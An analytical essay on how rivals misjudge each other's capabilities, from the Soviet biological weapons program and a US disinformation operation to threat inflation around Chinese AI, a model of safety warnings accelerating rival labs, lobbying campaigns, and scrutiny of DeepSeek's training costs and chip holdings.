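That program dated from about 1928. By the late 1960s it was so unproductive that Soviet commanders considered ending it, according to a scientist who later worked in it. The expanded program used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or drug-resistant, and it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. At its peak the program employed tens of thousands of people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Most did not officially know its purpose. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive.

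In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, recalls stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax. Some genetically modified agents were ready by 1990 but none reached the stockpile, according to slides by the historian Milton Leitenberg (University of Maryland's CISSM, 2013).

The KGB, the Soviet security service, repeatedly told Soviet scientists in briefings that the Americans were doing the same, but never gave any evidence. The claim had once been true. The American program still existed in August 1967, when a secret Soviet decree reviewed evidence of it and called for matching preparations. After Nixon ended the program, Soviet officials suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies. The Soviet health minister visited the former American laboratories in August 1972, while workers were converting them for cancer research, and complained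 that the visit was superficial.

American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) describes how the United States passed false information to Moscow through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence (GRU) officer secretly working for the Americans. Leitenberg dates the operation from about 1965 to mid-1971. It was first meant to mislead the Soviets about which diseases the Americans were turning into weapons. After November 1969, the Americans added a story that they still had a covert offensive program. The operation ended after the FBI briefed State Department officials working on arms control and one of them alerted the National Security Council. Historians do not know whether the Americans sent Moscow a final message to correct the story.

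The American deception may have encouraged the Soviet expansion, but nobody has shown that it did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the program. According to a review, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held and led to the huge growth in anthrax production. The timing fits, since the operation ended only months before the Soviet decision. But Leitenberg found no trace of the false story in the available Politburo documents or in any account of the decision, and none of the former insiders he asked had heard of it. This evidence against a link is weaker because the Russian government still keeps most of the relevant files secret.

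The Soviet Union had other reasons to expand its biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for modern biology and knew that the leadership paid for weapons more readily than for medicines. Zilinskas thinks that Ovchinnikov and a general who favored biological weapons used the supposed American threat to win over doubters. He also thinks the heads of the KGB and GRU must have known that the American program had ended. That is hard to reconcile with the deception, in which the GRU heard through one of its own officers that the program was continuing.

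Leitenberg lists another possible motive, that the end of the American program gave the Soviets a chance to gain an advantage. Soviet planners could therefore have wanted the expansion whether or not they believed Nixon. More convincing proof might have changed their minds if they thought he was lying and wanted to match a rival, but not if they believed him and wanted to get ahead.

While Soviet scientists were hearing about an American biological weapons program that no longer existed, Western governments greatly underestimated the Soviet program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged that American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s was meager and often of dubious value. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials covered up the cause. The Reagan administration did accuse the Soviets of making weapons from fungal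 toxins, but according to Leitenberg they never produced any.

Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) made public internal documents that show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up. Mikhail Gorbachev received a memorandum that described the program but also said the Americans had one too. He then told Western leaders that his country had no such weapons and that he had heard their countries did. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation in 1992.

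### When a safety warning makes a rival speed up

An honest disclosure can also provoke a rival. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, it warned defenders but also showed competitors how far Anthropic had got. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with two AI laboratories. One privately learns whether its AI system is dangerous and whether it has made an advance that the other could still catch up with. If it has proof of a danger, it can publish a warning, which takes resources to prepare. The warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal the laboratory's progress. Defenders then take precautions, and the rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up.

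The rival learns two things from a warning. Speeding up is riskier than it thought, which is a reason to hold back. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangers, so the warning also suggests that the other laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. The rival will speed up only if it thinks the chance that the other laboratory is advanced is at least:

u = (cost of speeding up + added risk cost − gain if the other is not advanced) / (gain if it is advanced − gain if it is not)

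In Ding's example, the rival gains 10 by speeding up if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Speeding up also subtracts 3 from the rival's payoff, or 6 if a danger is confirmed, so u = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 60%. Among laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced. Pursuit occurs with some probability whenever this share exceeds u, as it does here.

In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after only some warnings. When it does, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory only 1, so advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often. If the rival never sped up after a warning, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would be worthwhile. If it always did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up just often enough to keep the advanced share of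 warnings at 60%, where it does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

A reward for reporting upsets this balance by leading more of the advanced laboratories to warn, which makes pursuit more attractive. The rival then speeds up more often, until enough advanced laboratories go silent again to bring their share back to 60%. The table shows the result in Ding's example, where a laboratory also gains 0.75 from the precautions that its warning prompts.

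| Reward for warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The percentages of laboratories that warn are out of those that have found a danger. A moderate reward makes an accident less likely than no reward does, but a large reward makes one more likely than if nobody could warn. A regulator who checked only the published warnings could miss this. All the warnings would be accurate, and at every reward except the largest, exactly 60% would come from advanced laboratories, however often the rival was speeding up.

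In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk if the laboratory gets no reward for giving them. An accident would harm the laboratory too, so it warns only when it expects the resulting precautions to reduce the danger more than the resulting pursuit increases it. This would not hold for a company that warned partly for publicity.

Ding also found that it could help to add a confidential channel to defenders, which the rival cannot see. When the reward is 3.25 and the channel prompts two-thirds as much protection as a public warning, adding it cuts the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 61% to 8%. It also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times larger.

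These results depend on the rival being able to catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival, so advanced laboratories would have a reason to publicize their lead.

No case yet shows a safety warning speeding up a competitor. OpenAI expanded a program giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the program had been running since February and may have been purely defensive. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test results, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning. Another of Ding's examples shows a company reacting to rumors of a rival's progress rather than to a safety warning. OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of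 fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's example, a rival learns very little from a laboratory's silence. With a reward of 3.25, about 82% of advanced laboratories that find a danger don't warn about it. Before the laboratory decides whether to warn, the rival puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 22%. Hearing no warning lowers this only to 20%, which is still low enough for the rival to keep to its planned pace.

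A rival that planned for the worst case would assume that the other laboratory was advanced, whether or not that laboratory had issued a warning. The rival would always speed up, because it would expect to gain 10 and lose at most 6. Silence would no longer protect a laboratory from pursuit, so about 33% of laboratories that found a danger would warn, up from 21%. But the rival would also race against every laboratory that had found nothing.

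## Who gains when a rival's strength is exaggerated or played down

Officials rarely see a rival's AI work directly. They rely on companies, intelligence agencies, advocacy groups and journalists to tell them how advanced it is, and many of these sources could gain or lose money, budgets or influence depending on the answer.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq and listed four signs of threat inflation. The claim may go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. The person making it may assume the worst on several unrelated questions, or judge evidence of danger by a lower standard than evidence of safety. The argument may also be circular, as when officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostility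 as evidence of his weapons and his weapons as evidence of his hostility.

These tests compare a claim with the evidence its maker had at the time, because whether a forecast comes true doesn't show whether it was exaggerated. American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, but an official who repeated their judgment along with its caveats was not inflating the threat. The agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked, yet officials described him as a madman who would take almost any risk to do so. Shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration published part of the agencies' estimate and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. Kaufmann blames officials rather than the agencies for the errors, which seems too generous to the agencies, since their analysts had trusted unreliable informants.

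A planner can assume the worst about a rival without inflating the threat, as long as the planner says it is the worst case. "We cannot rule out that China has a secret model as good as ours" is a worst-case assumption, but dropping "we cannot rule out that" turns it into threat inflation unless the speaker has evidence for the claim. People can also play a threat down, for example by demanding proof of every smuggled chip while accepting a rival's assurances without any.

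### How exaggeration wins arguments

Kaufmann thinks much of the administration's success came from shifting the debate to whether Saddam might attack Americans. Most experts agreed that the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbors without overthrowing him. Few voters had settled views on the threat to Americans, and politicians who doubted it risked looking soft on national security. Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

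The same technique could work in a debate about AI regulation. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want mandatory safety tests. If a lobbyist persuades 15 of them that the vote is really about beating China, the tests lose 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind about the tests.

The White House also chose which intelligence the public saw. It paid Iraqi exiles for information, although they stood to gain from Saddam's overthrow. AI companies similarly control what outsiders learn about their unreleased models. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes part of the Iraq account, arguing that neither presidential power nor fear after the September 11 attacks explains why the exaggeration succeeded.

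The people who gain from an exaggerated threat usually have more reason to act than the people who pay for it. A $10 billion defense contract costs the average American household about $75, too little for most people to spend time opposing it, while the contractor can easily afford lobbyists.

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how groups with such concentrated interests trade support because none can get its way alone. In Germany before the First World War, the navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Together they made more enemies than any of them wanted, and they defended their policies by telling the public that hostile powers were encircling Germany. In the United States, AI laboratories that want power plants, contractors that want orders and legislators who want tougher trade rules could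 likewise support a program to beat China, even if each cares about only one part of it.

Such interests are only one possible cause of threat inflation. In 2009, the political scientists Thrall and Jane Cramer edited a collection that compares domestic politics with three other explanations. Realists point to the real uncertainty states face, psychologists to errors of judgment, and constructivists to shared ideas about who counts as an enemy. Under these three explanations, even officials with nothing to gain can exaggerate a threat.

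### Who could gain in AI

The table lists what each group could gain. It isn't evidence that anyone in the group is exaggerating.

| Group | Possible gain if China looks strong | Possible gain if China looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| American AI laboratories | Subsidies, lighter regulation and limits on Chinese competitors | Investors who trust that the American lead is safe |
| Defense contractors and agencies | Larger budgets | Credit for what they have already spent |
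| Chip sellers | An argument that export controls have failed | An argument that sales to China are safe |
| Supporters of export controls | An argument for tighter controls | An argument that the controls are working |
| People who want to slow AI down | An argument for a treaty with China | An argument that America has time to slow down |
| Chinese developers | Customers, investors and recruits | Less risk of sanctions |
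| Chinese officials | Prestige, and an argument that American controls are futile | Less reason for America to tighten controls |

Every group could gain from either exaggerating a rival's strength or playing it down, so knowing that someone has an interest often doesn't reveal which way they would lean. A chip seller could tell one senator that China is catching up despite export controls and another that China is too far behind to be dangerous.

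*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and another House committee, recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building up American open models. American developers of open models would gain customers from these measures, whether or not the security concerns are sound.

Chinese officials and state media boast of the country's progress and also complain that Americans exaggerate it. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) accuses the United States of "threat inflation" and calls an American intelligence assessment hysterical. According to the article, the assessment described China as the most capable competitor in AI, aiming to overtake the United States by 2030. That description of China's aims is hardly inflated, since the Chinese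 government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies also have reasons to stay quiet, particularly if they use smuggled chips or have trained their models on American ones.

### The China race in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, is the most detailed account of how American companies have used the race with China. In one of its earliest examples, taken from The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

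Other companies used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and tied every proposal to the country, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

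Defense companies wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, a military software company, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer doesn't show that warnings about China led to the contracts or the larger budget requests, and AI was also becoming much more useful to armies in those years.

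Politicians and companies disagree about whether the AI race with China calls for restricting chip exports. The Biden administration restricted them to slow China down, and Anthropic wanted tighter restrictions. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by selling its technology everywhere. David Sacks took a similar view in the Trump administration, preferring that Chinese AI run on American chips.

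Transformer argues that Washington has misunderstood China's aims. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" toward general AI. These documents are good evidence that China hasn't openly committed to a race to AGI, but weaker evidence against a secret project, which a government would leave out of its published plans.

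Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded two research organizations that helped shape Biden's policy toward China. The article criticizes that policy's assumptions, so the funding doesn't seem to have shielded those organizations from criticism. But the article also calls for international cooperation on AI risk, which fits the funder's concern with global catastrophes.

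### Paid influencers and fake accounts

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a type of political fundraising group), has raised more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was running a campaign through social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes Lorenz's report, the influencers first praised American AI while posting about family life or work, and the campaign later turned to China. Marketing agencies offered about $5,000 for a TikTok video, but some creators refused. People's Daily Online reproduces a sample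 script, ending with "I'm Team USA!", in which the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to beat America and worries that it could get her children's data and take American jobs.

The script fits one of Kaufmann's signs because it assumes the worst about both data and jobs, two questions that have little to do with each other. It also contains no estimate of what Chinese AI can do, so there is nothing to check. Its writers may still have believed it.

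Build American AI also spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help "beat China" by leaving their contact details, as Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data. The group then presented the 500,000 or more people who signed up as a grassroots movement. By the end of August it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

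Supporters of stricter rules also have money. Public First, which wants tighter regulation than its rival network Leading the Future, received $1 million from Dario Amodei, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate, Alex Bores of New York. These totals cover all the networks' election spending, so they don't show how much went on messages about China.

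Other campaigns pushed for America to sell China more chips. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. The evidence is a set of tracking links that lead to a marketing company, Urban Legend. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Other posts praised Nvidia's sales to China, but the links don't show who paid for those. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a separate network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts that has sided with Nvidia on export controls since November 2025. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find out who was behind the accounts.

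### The charge that foreigners fund the opposition

Some investors and politicians make the opposite accusation, that foreign money and propaganda are behind American opposition to AI. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data center planned for Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that local opponents were working for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had none and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). Tax records show that one of the accused groups had an income of only about $200,000 in 2024, according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026).

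A more careful version of the charge is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, points to three sources of influence:

- Chinese and Russian state media have criticized American data centers.
- Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Groups in this network have opposed data centers and chip export controls.
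- Twelve groups that oppose data centers have received more than $39 million from foreign donors.

The money seems to be real, but it doesn't show that China is behind the opposition. The donors to the twelve groups were mainly Swiss, British and Danish, and the groups also work on other causes. The institute treats the 107 days between a coalition's letter demanding a moratorium on data centers and a Senate bill to impose one as a sign of coordination, but sponsors of bills often respond to public campaigns. The institute acknowledges that prosecutors have not charged any organization in Singham's network under the law on foreign agents.

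The evidence for covert Chinese posting is better. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of probably Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. OpenAI thought a private Chinese company was probably running them for provincial governments. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said the debate over data centers predated the operation and there were no signs the operation had succeeded. OpenAI depends on data centers and could have used the discovery to discredit opponents of data centers, so this modest conclusion is more credible than it would be from a neutral source.

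Alethea, a company that tracks online influence, also found foreign accounts spreading criticism of data centers. But Richards found that most of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of accurate American journalism, and Alethea said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls showing that by May, 71% of registered voters opposed having a data center nearby, up from about half the previous August. A few little-read accounts are unlikely to have caused so large a change, especially when residents could see their own electricity bills.

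Even so, the accusation continues. On December 3, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to look into Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*).

### How to judge an estimate from an interested source

A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. In 1961 the US Army and Navy had a budgetary interest in a low estimate of Soviet missile numbers, and their low estimate was right.

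A reader should instead ask how likely the speaker would have been to make the claim if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that China is three months or a year behind, and a laboratory that wants subsidies announces that the gap is three months. If it would have said so in either case, the reader has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the gap must be a year. If the laboratory would always say so when it was true, but only half the time when it was false, the probability of a three-month gap rises to:

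0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%

The estimate itself usually matters more than the motives behind it. Readers can start by asking who took the measurement and what they could observe. If ten articles repeat the same anonymous official, they count as one piece of evidence.

The baseline matters because a comparison can mislead even when each figure in it is correct. When Wang said that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, listeners needed to know whether he meant military budgets, all government spending or private investment too, since American companies alone spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. The claim that China had 6,000 times more computing power than reported was also wrong because of its baseline.

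An honest estimate should also have a range. CNAS, for example, put China 3 to 12 months behind. An advocate of faster building could mislead readers by quoting only the 3 months, and a chip seller could do so by quoting only the 12.

The accuracy of past warnings about Chinese AI is harder to check, because they seldom include a number and a date. Altman's 2017 warning about a large Chinese state project was more specific. Nine years later, Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which a project on that scale would need.

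## DeepSeek R1 and the claims of hidden Chinese chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI claimed that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not admit it. DeepSeek had just released R1, which roughly matched one of America's best models, and had earlier reported spending very little to train the model R1 was built on. People who argued about DeepSeek often failed to distinguish between what one training run had cost, how many chips the company had, and whether it had got them legally.

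### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model with open weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The same passage said this excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips.

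On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason. The company gave V3 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarded correct final answers, without showing it human examples of how to reach them. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek reported for both, according to Epoch AI. But DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's profit margin explained most of the difference.

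A week later, on January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company's market value dropped by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors worried that AI companies might not need to spend so much on chips. Fortune (2025) reported that many people in Silicon Valley thought the market was wrong, because serving cheap AI to more users would still take powerful chips. Fortune also gave $6 million as the claimed cost of R1, although DeepSeek had published that figure for V3.

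The cost of V3 had been public for a month by then. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model in December without causing alarm. They thought R1 got more attention partly because it was "a Chinese surprise". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the response "a bit overhyped" in *Import AI 398* and expected American laboratories to do much better with their greater computing power.

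### Who said DeepSeek was hiding chips

Wang made his claim to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos, four days before the crash. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, according to Fortune (2025), adding that the company could not talk about them because of American export controls. He did not explain where the figure came from. His company, Scale AI, supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Newsio (2025), so DeepSeek was competing with his customers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competed with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

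Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate on January 31. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100", because Nvidia's Hopper generation includes weaker chips made for China as well as the H100. Wang's number may have been a garbled version of the same estimate. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed chip data to subscribers, so most readers could not check how it had reached the figure.

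Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted stricter export controls, used the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips in an essay that month. He added that nobody could be certain of it, according to extracts published by AI for Less Suffering. Amodei guessed that the chips had cost about $1 billion and that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many.

In April the House Select Committee on China raised the number to over 60,000. Its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said DeepSeek was "reportedly" using that many Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by getting around export controls. The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025), so it was not separate evidence. Nine days later the committee dropped these qualifiers in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), which said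 Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other sellers.

Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and said the work fully complied with export rules, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since proof of smuggling would have strengthened the case for restricting its sales. It knew its direct customers, but not necessarily who had bought its chips second-hand.

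DeepSeek benefited from looking efficient, and if it had used illegal chips, it would have had good reason not to disclose them. But it had published unusually detailed information about V3, which outsiders could test.

### Checking the cost of the training run

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

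training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800 hours for this main stage of training, which is 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Each chip therefore averaged:

(3.3 × 10^24) / (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second

An H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, so DeepSeek got roughly 35% of full speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

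A later DeepSeek paper on hardware, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), supports the figure. It reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip hours. The paper reports that the chips ran at 39% of full speed, counting some operations that the simple formula leaves out. Epoch AI got 23%, but it compared the speed with the chip's higher limit for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

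These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, which doesn't prove that they are true. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but DeepSeek itself reported the number of training tokens and the hours of chip time. Some people doubted the numbers because Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much compute and was clearly worse than V3. Epoch AI replied that Llama 3 lacked several of V3's design improvements.

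Even if every number is right, the calculation doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned. A company with 50,000 H800s could train V3 on 2,048 of them for 54 days and report the same cost as a company that owned only 2,048. The larger company could use the rest for experiments, serving customers or another model.

SemiAnalysis therefore did not need to dispute the training run. Patel and colleagues likened the $6 million to one item on a parts list and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly counted hundreds of earlier experiments among the costs left out of the $5.6 million figure. It concluded that it was unfair to compare that figure with the hundreds of millions that American companies needed.

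### How many chips, and how many of them illegal

SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The other 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, which Nvidia sold to China after the United States banned the H800. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, an older chip, in 2021. Adding those gives 60,000, which is probably how the House committee got its number.

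The table converts each kind to H100-equivalents, using the speed at which it does 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Estimated number | H100e | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until late 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

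If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek had a little over half the computing power that Wang had claimed, and only the H100s, a sixth of the chips, were clearly suspect. Even those might have been legal if DeepSeek was renting them abroad. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek could build such a large stock mainly because export controls had come late. Training V3 would have needed only about a fifth of the H800s.

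The estimate is believable. CyberScoop, citing the House committee's findings, reported that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could afford a large stock of chips. Anthropic has also described chip smuggling in China as widespread, according to IBTimes UK, but it had a reason to stress the problem because it wanted tighter controls. Neither point shows that DeepSeek bought smuggled chips.

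### What came out later

Patel and colleagues noticed that the first version of DeepSeek's paper on R1 left out how much compute its training took. They thought DeepSeek had omitted the figure because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a revised version in Nature that included the figure.

The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make an experimental version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 more to make R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 per chip hour. In January, Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million, but warned that it did not know how many answers the model generated at each step of training. If DeepSeek's number is correct, Patel and colleagues were wrong to treat the missing number as a large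 one, and a worst-case planner would have made the same mistake.

Peer review only weakly supports the $294,000 figure, because reviewers do not audit a company's chip records. The reviewers questioned DeepSeek about distillation because OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that it had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, which already contained AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, told the journal that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories had got good results from DeepSeek's method without copying, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

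According to the hardware paper, DeepSeek designed the network for V3's chips to connect up to 16,384 of them, but connected just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips, although it may have had more elsewhere.

DeepSeek's later record is also evidence against a huge hidden stock of chips. In September 2025, the American government institute that later tested Kimi K3 found DeepSeek's V3.1 behind the best American models, particularly in programming and hacking. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei said in 2026 that DeepSeek and similar companies had publicly blamed a lack of Nvidia chips for falling behind. In Raschka's comparison of December 2026, the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, not DeepSeek. DeepSeek would probably have done better if it had 50,000 spare H100s, though chips do not guarantee a good model.

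In a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, offered a different explanation for DeepSeek's success. Citing internal Nvidia documents, he wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently on H800s (House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to one document, V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. The sentence giving this figure matches one in DeepSeek's own report word for word, so Nvidia may have copied it rather than confirmed the figure independently. Moolenaar also repeated the charges that DeepSeek used restricted chips and stole from American AI companies.

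### What the shock changed

R1's clearest effect on other laboratories was that they copied its methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1. Demand for chips also rose, according to Patel and colleagues, who saw the new models push up H100 rental prices within days.

Many executives used DeepSeek to support what they already wanted. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reported that at Davos they called for more data centers and the right balance of regulation to stay ahead of China. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, still thought the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models". These statements don't show that any company built more or cut safety work because of R1.

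The most concrete change in Washington came in April 2025, when the government began requiring a license to sell H20s to China. This was effectively a ban, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* put the potential cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. The House committee's report did not cause the decision, because Nvidia had disclosed the new requirement earlier that week. R1 may have contributed, since H20s are well suited to running reasoning models, but officials had been tightening chip controls since 2022.

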